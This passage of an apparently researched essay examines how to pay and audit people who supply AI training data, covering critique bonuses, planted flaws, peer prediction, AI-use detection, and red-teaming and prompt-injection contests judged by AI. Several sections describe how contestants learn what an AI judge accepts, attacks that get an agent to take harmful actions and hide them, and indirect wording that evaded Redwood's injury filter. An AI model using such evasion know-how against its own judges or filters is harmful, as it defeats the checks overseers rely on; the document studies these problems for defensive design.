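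McAleese and colleagues think people missed so many bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they lacked specialist knowledge, for example of particular software libraries. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also to include a bug that didn't exist. If the contractors had reported problems they were less sure of, they would probably have caught more bugs and raised more false alarms, as the models did. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training, so a buyer can't use their results to decide how large to make the penalty.

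They also cannot show whether better incentives would have produced longer reviews. The paper states that OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs and review code, but it doesn't give their rate of pay or mention any bonus or penalty.

The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural bugs in the study, partly because a contractor had already noticed all the natural ones. If planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones, a buyer who uses them to estimate how many flaws were missed will overestimate the number. CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on inserted bugs, also learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among them. People who earn bonuses only for planted flaws might do the same, so a buyer should vary the flaws and copy real mistakes where possible.

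Reviewers often miss mistakes. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read its critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. But they suggest that a single unaided reader can't reliably tell whether an answer has flaws.

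### Why better AI weakens the reason to check

Many critics now review an AI system's answer and correct it if necessary. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) show that paying these critics based on whether the final answer is right gives them less and less reason to check as the AI improves.

In a simple version of their model, the AI is wrong with probability $p$, the reviewer catches a share $e$ of its errors, and checking that carefully costs the reviewer $e^2/2$ dollars' worth of effort per answer. The buyer pays $R$ dollars for each correct final answer. The reviewer maximises

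$$R(1-p+pe)-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

and therefore chooses $e=pR$.

A reviewer paid $5 per correct answer catches half of the errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. When the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer with the same pay catches 5% of the errors. To raise that to half, the buyer would have to pay $50 per correct answer, and almost all of the money would go to answers that were already correct before review.

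Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. They prove that when reviewers earn a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to $1/p$. A more complicated rule may slow the growth, but pay still rises without limit if the rule depends only on accuracy and has to work at every error rate. Such rules include paying reviewers for agreeing with one another. The result extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon's research implies that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

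In this example, the final answers still improve, from 95% correct with the weaker AI to 99.05% with the stronger one. Buyers who only want correct answers may not mind that reviewers have almost stopped checking, but it should concern buyers of critiques, who are paying for the errors that reviewers catch.

Paying only for caught errors avoids much of the expense. If the reviewer earns $R$ dollars for each error caught, and nothing for answers that were already right, effort is again $pR$. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a $50 bonus per error leads the reviewer to catch half the errors, at an average cost of 25 cents per answer. But the reviewer earns a bonus only once in every 200 answers. With a $50 reward and a $1 penalty for a false report, the reviewer also gains by reporting any suspicion with more than a 2% chance of being right. The buyer would have to raise the penalty too, and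 few people would want a job with rare large bonuses and occasional large fines.

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme that uses planted flaws. The buyer secretly gives the reviewer a wrong AI answer on a share $\rho$ of the items, and pays a bonus of $b$ dollars for each one the reviewer corrects. In the simple model, effort becomes

$$e=\rho b,$$

which does not depend on how accurate the AI is. If the buyer alters 10% of items and pays $5 for each correction, the reviewer catches half of all errors. The bonuses again cost an average of 25 cents per answer, but the reviewer earns one about every 20 answers. The buyer also knows the right answers to the altered items in advance, so nobody has to investigate whether the reviewer deserves the bonus.

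The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to recognise the altered items. If they can tell that an ordinary item has only a 4% chance of being altered, they catch 20% of its errors instead of half. If they can always tell, they don't check ordinary items at all. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that someone later corrected, because these look exactly like the AI's other mistakes. Invented errors are easier to produce in large numbers but may look odd. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* supports using realistic items. In its experiments with paid annotators, questions with known answers that resembled the ordinary work revealed more about how people were working than standard attention checks did.

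The evidence for the full scheme comes from simulated reviewers who behave as the model assumes. Yin and colleagues report that it cuts the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 70% to 80%, but real people might respond quite differently. The model also assumes that reviewers never "correct" an answer that was right. A reviewer who wants a $5 bonus could easily make such a false correction, so a buyer would probably need to add a penalty for them.

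*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a buyer rewards the appearance of checking. In the experiment, 180 people identified objects in distorted pictures. They saw an AI's suggestion and could accept it or answer for themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to answer for themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence for answering correctly themselves on pictures where the AI was unsure.

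| Bonus for answering without the AI | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| On every picture | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's suggestion, but many then entered the same answer themselves. Some had honestly reached the same conclusion, while others told the researchers they did it for the bonus. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in accuracy, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to be convincing with 60 people in each group. The experiment had no secretly altered suggestions, so it doesn't test Yin and colleagues' scheme. It does suggest paying reviewers for errors they catch rather than for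 choosing to check.

### Paying critics when nobody knows the answer

Some judgements have no definite error to plant. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a story's ending feels forced without either being wrong. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, handles such cases by paying people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, Miller and colleagues proved that if everyone starts with the same beliefs and other people are honest, each person does best by being honest too.

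One version pays for agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose Ann and Ben read the same 100 stories and flag those with forced endings. Each flags 30, and 20 of these are the same stories. They therefore agree on 80 stories, the 20 that both flagged and the 60 that neither did. If each had flagged 30 stories at random, they would have agreed on about

$$0.3^2+0.7^2=58\%.$$

The buyer pays each of them a dollar times the difference, or 22 cents per story. The buyer can estimate the 58% by comparing Ann's verdicts with Ben's verdicts on different stories.

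If Ben is honest, Ann earns nothing by flagging stories at random, because she agrees with him only as often as she would by chance. She also earns nothing by flagging none, because she would agree with Ben on 70% of stories but also on 70% of mismatched pairs. Paying only for agreement would be much worse, because Ann and Ben could agree on all 100 stories by flagging none.

They can still beat the better scheme by using an irrelevant cue. If both flag the 30 longest stories, they agree every time, compared with the 58% expected by chance. Each earns 42 cents per story, almost twice as much as for honest work. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither person can earn more by changing strategy while the other doesn't, even by switching to honest work, and the buyer learns nothing useful from the reports.

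People do find such equilibria. In *Trick or Treat*, the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had groups of people play a repeated game, and the players coordinated on uninformative reports. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic reporting. Annotators who never meet would find it harder to coordinate than people in a repeated game. But honest reports took little effort in the game, while an annotator has to read the story first, so paying nothing for honesty could also go badly.

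Language models now make coordination easy, because annotators who ask the same model will give similar answers without communicating. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer ask a model too. The buyer then groups the items by the model's answer and measures agreement beyond chance within each group. If Ann and Ben both copy the buyer's model exactly, they both give the same answer to every item in a group. Their answers then agree as often on different items as on the same item, so they earn nothing.

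Zhang and colleagues tested this on real annotations, including 10,461 in which people recruited on Prolific compared AI answers. They replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always chose the most common answer. They then measured how often a real annotator would score higher than a cheat, where 50% is no better than guessing. The real annotator scored higher 65% of the time under plain agreement, 70% under agreement beyond chance and 85% under the new method.

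This is an improvement, but an error rate of 15% is too high to justify withholding someone's pay without further checks. The buyer in this test also used the same model as the cheats. Zhang and colleagues found that the method is often much less effective when the models differ, and that it can't reliably catch people who do the work and then blend their own answers with a model's. No one was paid according to the scores, so the test shows that the method can detect some kinds of cheating but doesn't show whether it makes people work harder.

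These schemes were designed for simple verdicts. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extends them to written reviews by having a language model predict one reviewer's text from another's. A review earns more if it makes the other one easier to predict. On reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, average scores distinguished human-written reviews from those written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants.

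Peer prediction can penalize critics for noticing what others miss. Suppose Ann spots a subtle problem in a story and thinks there is only a 10% chance that Ben will flag it. Ben flags 30% of stories overall, so on average Ann would lose 20 cents by flagging this one and earn 20 cents by keeping quiet. Critics who find the least obvious flaws are often the most valuable. A buyer could use peer prediction for routine verdicts, but should pay separately for unusual criticisms after an expert has confirmed them.

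## Checking submissions and catching strategic behaviour

Every pay rule depends on checking what contributors submit, and some checks cost much more than others. A project can run a program over every submission, but it has to reserve human review for samples, disputes and the people who earn the most.

### The order of the checks

Searching for repeated text comes first because it takes almost no effort. Deleting only exact copies misses any copy with a single changed character. To find attacks built on the same template, the organisers of the late-2025 prompt injection contest turned each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks whose lists were similar.

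Someone who submits dozens of near-copies is probably reusing a trick, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with fill-in-the-blank attacks. Near-copies from different people are harder to interpret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a group of 19 similar attacks from nine contestants, who may have shared a template or all known the same published technique.

Differently worded submissions can also exploit the same weakness. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) describes a contest in which teams wrote secure software and attacked each other's programs. The organisers had no automatic way to tell which bug reports were duplicates, so they had to check that each submitted fix dealt with only one defect. This took more of their time than any other task.

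The buyer can then work out what share of the accepted work came from the top few contributors. A high share is normal in contests and no reason for suspicion, but it shows whose work to read. If one person wrote a third of the attacks, a model trained on them will learn a lot about that person's habits.

Re-running accepted attacks shows which ones worked only by luck. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, so a persistent contestant can collect breaks with very unreliable attacks. In the prompt injection contest, accepted attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half of the time when the organisers repeated them, but many failed. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules*, written for a 2023 contest, warned entrants that the organisers would evaluate each entry only once and were not responsible for the effects of chance. A buyer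 who wants dependable attacks could run each one ten more times and pay in proportion to the successes. An unreliable attack should still earn something, since real attackers can also keep trying.

Re-running a submission on the model doesn't check whether the validator judged the result correctly. To check that, the buyer needs a second validator who sees neither the first verdict nor the contributor's name, because someone who knows that a colleague has accepted a submission may go along with it. The buyer can also include cases with known answers to measure how often each validator is wrong.

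Appeals reveal good work that validators rejected, but not bad work that they accepted, because contributors have no reason to appeal when they've been paid. A project that relies on appeals to correct mistakes will therefore accept too much work unless it also rechecks a random sample of accepted submissions. Appeals also take time, which matters when a prize goes to whoever is first. In its spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan used the original submission time if an appeal succeeded.

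Finally, the buyer can ask the top earners how they did it. Microsoft ran a contest for attacks on an email assistant and asked the four leading teams about their strategies. The winner, who competed alone, had solved 36 levels by building up prompts in small steps and testing them. The winner pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own account first and could read the assistant's replies, which contestants couldn't do. Top earners are also likely to know the loopholes in the pay rules. They will speak more freely if the buyer promises not to take back money for anything they admit.

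### How often to audit

Suppose a false claim, such as an attack that didn't really work, earns a contributor $g$ dollars if nobody checks it. If the buyer audits the claim, the contributor gets nothing for it and loses $F$ dollars of other pay. When the buyer audits a share $p$ of claims, a false one gains the contributor

$$(1-p)g-pF$$

on average. This is zero or less when

$$p\ge\frac{g}{g+F}.$$

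With $g$ at $1 and $F$ at $4, auditing 20% of claims is enough to make cheating unprofitable if audits always expose false claims. If audits expose only half of the false claims they check, the buyer has to audit 40%. If they expose fewer than one in five, even auditing every claim won't deter a contributor who cares only about money.

Raising $F$ is cheaper than auditing more. If a contributor is waiting for a $200 payment and will lose all of it for one false claim, the required audit rate falls from 20% to about 0.5% (1 in 201).

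Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of the honest work they examine. With the $4 penalty, an honest contributor who makes 100 submissions can expect 20 audits and one wrongful penalty, which costs $4. The $200 penalty saves the buyer almost the whole cost of auditing and raises the honest contributor's average loss only slightly, to about $4.90. But that loss falls entirely on the one honest contributor in 40 who loses everything.

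A second, independent check before anyone loses all their pay would reduce the risk of wrongly penalizing an honest writer this way to about one in 800, if the second auditor also wrongly rejects 5% of honest work. It would cost very little because so few cases would need a second check. Buyers should probably withhold all pay only for clear deception, and withhold just the bonus when a claim is doubtful.

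### How much work AI writes

Audits are less effective against contributors who have AI do their work, because the result may look good. Estimates of how many do this vary widely. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier and keystroke records to study MTurk workers who were summarising text.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones on MTurk and Prolific. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with their records of 712,930 submissions.

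| Platform and date | Task | Measured AI use |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 2023 | Summarising text | 33% to 46% of workers |
| MTurk, summer 2025 | Survey about drones | 84% of participants |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey about drones | 8% of participants |
| Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Studies of all kinds | 1% of submissions |

The two Prolific figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because most workers who used ChatGPT on submissions did so rarely. About 68% of the workers whose histories Sehgal and colleagues studied had done so at least once, but 21 people made 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% figure may understate AI use because it leaves out other AI services, which most of these workers also used. However, the study selected weekly ChatGPT users, which may have raised the figure.

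That 1% may not apply to a buyer of arguments and critiques, because AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and writing a good critique takes a long time and should pay well. Without those 21 people, the share of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%, so comparing all of one person's work may catch more than judging each submission alone.

Researchers rarely punished AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that banned AI, and the workers were paid for all 60. If researchers had been rejecting 5% of such submissions, all 60 would have been approved only about 5% of the time. Even with a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty needed to deter cheating under the audit formula is 19 times the gain. Losing the pay for one study is a much smaller penalty than that, although a rejection can also shut workers out of studies that require a high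 approval rate.

Where AI use is common, it can change the data substantially. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, requests for deletion appeared in about 30% of the apparently human answers and 11% of the suspected AI answers. The AI answers covered more points but were more alike. A red-teaming project meant to collect unexpected ideas, or a debate project meant to learn what persuades people, would be paying for a model's guesses instead.

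Suspected AI users were also more careless elsewhere. Only 67% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The leading models answered it correctly, so the suspected users had apparently used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

Disabling copying and pasting doesn't make people do the work. Xu and Malkin disabled it for another group on MTurk, and estimated that at least 27.5% of them still used AI. About another 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people not to use AI costs nothing, and on Prolific none in 50 were flagged after being asked, compared with four in 50 otherwise, though that difference could easily be chance.

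### Wrongly accusing people of using AI

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen AI-written ones. They most often judged by a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and about a third of them had noticed similar answers from several workers. These signs are weak grounds for refusing to pay someone. When two people read Xu and Malkin's survey answers, they accepted as genuine 11 participants who had admitted using AI or been flagged by the copying and pasting test. They also suspected six participants who had neither admitted it nor been flagged.

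The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written submissions and 2% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 submissions, the detector would flag 90 AI-written submissions and 198 human-written ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 84% of them, fewer than one flag in 200 would be wrong. Withholding pay based on the same detector could therefore be justified on one platform and grossly unfair on another. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of any suspicions they had.

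### Should contests ban AI?

Organisers of security contests faced this problem earlier than most, because AI agents can do much of what their contestants do. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that their own agent solved 19 of 20 puzzles in a contest with 163 teams, and briefly led another with more than 1,200. They had a reason to want impressive results, but an independent test the following year supports the same conclusion.

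Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, held a 24-hour contest with 17 new puzzles in which people could use AI openly. They then ran AI agents on the same puzzles without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second, and cost about $96 to run. In mid-2026, the security firm OtterSec offered $100,000 to fund better contest formats. AI now solves most puzzles in one go, according to Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, so the rankings increasingly measure how much each team spends on AI.

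A ban on automated attacks keeps a contest focused on human skill, but organisers can't easily enforce it online. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required contestants to write attacks by hand, but the submitted text can't prove that they did. Debono suggests having contestants share their screens or compete in one room. Either would make cheating harder, but meeting in one room would exclude most of the unknown talent that a public contest is meant to find.

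If organisers allow AI, they need scoring that still distinguishes skilled entrants from those who simply have more money. In Debono's experiment, teams built programs to play a shooting game against each other, so each team had to outdo its rivals rather than find a fixed answer. Rewarding the shortest solution, as HackAPrompt did with prompts, no longer does this well, because models are good at making one small improvement after another. Skill with AI can also make up for a lack of security knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that some people with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience achieved competitive scores.

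If humans and AI compete in separate tracks, organisers don't have to compare the two groups. One of the 2025 contests that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered ranked AI teams separately from human ones, and another admitted only AI teams and had a top prize of $50,000. Organisers still have to check the human track for AI use, though people who want to use AI have less reason to enter it secretly when they can win money openly elsewhere.

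Whether to allow AI should depend on what the developer is buying. A working attack is just as useful if AI wrote it, and the developer can test it. Openly allowing AI therefore makes sense, provided the prize isn't far above what the developer would pay to run the same AI itself. A judge's change of mind or a reader's reaction to a story has value only if it is human. For these tasks, developers should ban AI, pay people for their time and supervise them more closely. Santy and colleagues would put less effort into policing and more into making tasks that people want to do themselves. That may work for an entertaining debate, but it is less likely to work for repetitive tasks, such as writing hundreds of critiques.

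### Learning what the judge accepts

Many contests use an AI judge because people can't rule on thousands of submissions quickly. Contestants then learn what the judge accepts, which may differ from what the developer wants. In Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest, for example, contestants could make unlimited attempts and got an immediate verdict on each submission, so they could practise on the judge as well as on the target model.

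Even a fairly accurate judge can let many failed attacks into a dataset. In the prompt injection contest, the judges accepted 8,648 of 67,634 submissions. If they accepted every successful attack but also 2% of the failed ones, about 1,200 of the accepted submissions, or 14%, would be failed attacks. As with fooling bonuses, the problem grows as models improve, because fewer attacks succeed. If only ten of 1,000 submissions succeed, the same judge would also accept about 20 failed ones, so two-thirds of the accepted submissions would be failed attacks.

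This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random, but contestants look for them. Suppose one style of attack works 2% of the time, while another never works but the judge accepts it 6% of the time. A contestant who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" will drift towards the second style, perhaps without realising that it is worthless. A model trained on the results would learn to resist attacks that were never dangerous.

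In the prompt injection contest, a program checked the agent's actions and an AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 for hiding what had happened. An attack needed a score above 7 to count. The judge never saw the attacker's text, so attackers could not address it directly, though they could still influence the agent's reply. The organisers chose the threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. The threshold mattered a good deal, because about 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action and only about half of those counted as breaks.

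For the spring 2025 contest, British and American government experts helped calibrate the AI judges and ruled on appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes this process, but its main results don't include the judges' error rate or the share of appeals that succeeded. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to select attacks for their benchmark, which suggests that they didn't fully trust the original verdicts. The stricter judge was harder to exploit because contestants never got to practise on it.

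An organiser could go further and base the prizes on a hidden judge, using the visible one only for quick feedback. People would have to wait for their money, and some would resent it when the hidden judge rejected attacks that the visible one had accepted. The organiser should also have experts check a random sample of accepted attacks. With a sample of 200, they could estimate a 14% error rate to within about five percentage points.

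It also helps to discourage people from submitting entries they merely hope will pass. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the trade association for mobile networks, breaks ties in favour of the contestant with the higher share of successful submissions. This gives contestants a reason not to practise on the judge, though a mild one, since it matters only in a tie.

### Extra accounts and shared solutions

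Limits on what one person can earn give people a reason to open a second account. In Gray Swan's spring contest, someone with two accounts could have evaded the ban on repeating a break and also claimed a newcomer's prize. Gray Swan bans second accounts across its platform. Its $100 minimum for payment also makes it unprofitable to spread a few breaks over many accounts, though it hurts honest beginners too.

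In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the MTurk participants had IP addresses closely related to another participant's, and none of the Prolific participants did. These participants may have been running several accounts or working together, but people who share an office or household can also have related addresses. Identity checks at the time of payment are stronger evidence than an address.

Sharing solutions has a similar effect, because two people can collect money for one discovery. In the secure software contest, two teams could improve their chances of winning two prizes by using the same code. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* describes how the organisers used judges, software and tips from rival teams to find shared code, and disqualified teams for it. The organisers had no clear way to tell whether two teams had privately tested each other's programs before submitting them.

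Gray Swan forbade sharing attacks during its spring contest, but a pay rule could also discourage it. If everyone who submits essentially the same attack splits a single payment, telling a friend costs the discoverer money. But two people who find the same attack independently would also have to split the payment, and someone who submits it from two accounts would lose nothing.

### Holding back findings

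A contributor may also keep a discovery for a later round. Suppose it would earn $P$ dollars today and $P'$ next time, and has a probability $s$ of still being new and still working by then. Waiting pays better when

$$sP'>P.$$

If a $300 finding will be worth $1,000 in the next round, someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving until then gains $200 on average by waiting to submit it. Meanwhile, the developer has a weakness it could have fixed.

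Recurring contests with growing prizes strengthen the temptation to hold attacks back for a later round, but it disappears if contributors can submit the same attack in both rounds. They lose by reporting early only if the developer fixes the weakness or refuses to pay for it again. Prizes for being first make waiting riskier, and OpenAI's promise to top up recent bug reports when it raises its rates removes part of the gain from waiting. Withholding is very hard to detect because the developer has no record of findings that nobody submits. A burst of polished attacks in the first minutes of a new round is weak evidence of withholding, since the contributor may just have prepared well.

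### Work that nobody pays for

Disputes over unpaid work are likely whenever the buyer alone decides which submissions to accept and keeps the ones it rejects. Gray Swan's platform terms give the company and its partners a permanent licence to use every entry, whether or not it wins, and make the judges' decisions final. GSMA goes further by reserving the right to change its judging criteria at any time without notice and refusing to discuss its decisions with entrants.

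Such terms protect an organiser from long disputes, but they also let it use work it wrongly rejected without paying for it. A contributor who suspects this has less reason to attempt anything difficult or unusual, since validators are most likely to misjudge those submissions. The organiser can reassure contributors without much effort or expense by fixing the criteria before work starts, giving a reason for each rejection, allowing one appeal to a different validator, and either paying for rejected work or agreeing not to use it.

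## What models learn from the data

A pay rule can affect a model only through the submissions in its training data. A researcher could measure this effect by randomly assigning contributors to different pay rules, training a model on each group's work, and giving all the models the same tests. Several studies have done part of this, though the earliest used models that are tiny by current standards.

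### Questions written to fool a model

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 MTurk workers write questions about the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned some workers to fool BERT, a language model that answers by picking out a phrase from the passage, and others to fool a similar model called ELECTRA. The rest wrote questions with no model to fool. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, which took two or three minutes. Workers who had a model to fool also earned $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay by fooling it every time.

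Other workers checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of someone's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that person's work. This rule was fairly lenient. A worker who gave the wrong answer to 15% of their own questions and had 40 of them checked would have had about a 76% chance of passing.

The researchers then made three training sets of the same size, with the same number of questions about each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions the BERT group wrote, whether or not they fooled it, and the third came from workers with no model to fool. The table shows how often RoBERTa, which none of the workers had tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

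| RoBERTa's training questions | New questions that fooled BERT | Three older adversarial tests (average) | Eleven ordinary tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with no model to fool | 42.9% | 24.3% | 45.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 48.0% | 33.5% | 43.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 49.2% | 32.8% | 38.3% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT made it better at other adversarial questions but worse at ordinary ones. A random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, including those that failed, was about as useful on the adversarial tests and hurt performance on ordinary questions much less. A buyer who kept only the questions that earned a bonus would therefore have thrown away some of the better training data. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that asking people to fool a model may matter more than whether they succeed.

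Developers usually add new data to what they already have, and the researchers tried this too. RoBERTa averaged 47.4% on the eleven ordinary tests after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the 11,330 questions that had fooled BERT cut this to 42.1%, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 48.4%. BERT improved with both, rising from 21.3% to 30.1% with the questions that had fooled it and to 36.8% with ordinary ones.

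The workers seem to have learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. Only 50 of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions. The workers also wrote more questions that required numerical reasoning. In samples of 100, the random selection from the BERT group had 18 such questions, those that fooled BERT had 11 and the ordinary ones had 7. RoBERTa's scores on DROP, a separate test that relies heavily on numerical reasoning, followed the same order, at 38.1%, 34.1% and 24.4%.

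The ELECTRA group wrote no more number questions than the workers without a model, yet RoBERTa still did about 7 percentage points better on DROP after training on a random sample of that group's work. That gain doesn't seem to come from the bonus leading workers to write more number questions. DROP's questions also had to fool a model, so RoBERTa may have gained from practice with trick questions in general.

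The experiment can't isolate the effect of the bonus, because only workers with a model to fool could earn it, and those workers also had a different task and could watch the model answer. If trying to fool a model did make workers more careful, as Nie and colleagues had suggested, the benefit was too small to offset whatever else made these workers' questions worse training data for ordinary tests.

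### Twenty rounds of collection

Kaushik and colleagues' workers tried to fool the same two models throughout. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adversarial data become more useful if researchers keep retraining the model that workers are trying to fool. MTurk workers wrote statements about ten passages, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. Some workers had no model to fool, some faced one fixed model, and some faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements over 20 rounds.

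Workers earned a bonus when their statement fooled the model and other workers confirmed its label. Three people had to agree, or four out of five if the first three were split. This rule was stricter than checking a fifth of the questions. It removed 37% of the statements written against the retrained model and 30% of those written without a model.

Researchers then wrote a separate test about the same passages, without trying to fool any model. The model trained on statements from the retrained-target group got 15.6% of the test wrong, compared with about 21% for the model trained on ordinary statements. But ordinary statements produced the better model for the first four rounds. They also cost about half as much each, so a project with a small budget would have done better buying ordinary statements.

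Workers could earn the bonus in the same way whether they faced the fixed model or the retrained one, but those facing the retrained model produced significantly better training data. This is probably because retraining changed which statements earned the bonus. Once a trick had fooled the fixed model, workers could keep using it for 20 rounds. The retrained model had learned from earlier rounds, so workers had to find new tricks. Retraining therefore partly replaced a rule against repeats, and nobody had to decide which attacks were the same. However, workers fooled the retrained model less and less often, which reduced their bonuses.

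The improvement did not extend much beyond the ten passages. On two existing tests with other material, models trained on each of the three kinds of data performed about equally well, and no better than the starting model. Wallace and colleagues collected roughly 700 statements per passage, so their result suggests that sustained attacks can cover a narrow subject well. Together with Kaushik and colleagues' results, this result gives little reason to expect such data to improve a model on unrelated tasks.

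### Redwood's filter for violent stories

Developers who buy attacks often care more about preventing rare failures than about average accuracy. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood Research's attempt to build a filter that would block any story continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the filter rated as safe. The researchers trained the filter on these passages and on paraphrases written by GPT-3, then asked the contractors to attack it again.

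For some of the attacks, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter and suggested replacements. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes with the original filter to 26 minutes with the final one when they had the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes when they didn't. In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version of the filter each day without saying which, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the increase.

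These times also show how training on attacks changes what attackers earn. If Redwood had paid $5 per failure, a contractor using the tool would have made about $23 an hour against the original filter and $11.50 against the final one. At a fixed wage of $20 an hour, each failure would have cost Redwood about $4.30 at first and $8.70 later. Ziegler and colleagues could not report the contractors' actual hourly pay because Redwood hired them through a third party.

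The contractors' attacks on the final filter were mostly indirect. For example, one passage implied that a character's father had already died. Using the same tool, one researcher took about an hour to find a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The filter had therefore become harder to break in the ways the contractors usually tried, but it could still miss an obvious death.

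Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the researchers' use of other attack methods. The task may also have contributed. An implied injury counted as much as a graphic one, so contractors who wanted to submit many successes had no reason to spend an hour looking for something more graphic. During the final tests, the researchers also removed the "unsure" option for the people checking passages, which led the checkers to accept more borderline cases. Paying more for severe failures might have produced more useful attacks, but Redwood did not test this.

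Training had no visible effect on the filter's performance on ordinary stories. The original and final filters each missed two of 2,447 injuries and blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. A developer who looked only at ordinary use would have seen no benefit from the contractors' work.

The filter had 304 million parameters, but developers now train far larger models on attacks, as Reflection did with Beam. Reflection paid for red-teaming by the hour, while Gray Swan trained its attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from prize contests. Because Beam was trained to resist attacks and Shade to make them, comparing the two can't show which way of paying produces better training data.

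### From human debates to a trained debater

Data from debaters and judges can help train one model to argue and another to judge the arguments. Arnesen and colleagues used it for both in 2024. They first trained a small Llama 3 model to imitate debates from Michael and colleagues' project and debates between copies of GPT-4. They also trained GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using human judges' decisions. Without that training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants had the right answer only half the time.

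The debating model then practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in its side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31%, when it had only imitated earlier debates, to 67% after full training. The human debates gave it a starting point, but most of its skill at winning therefore came from practice. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same period.

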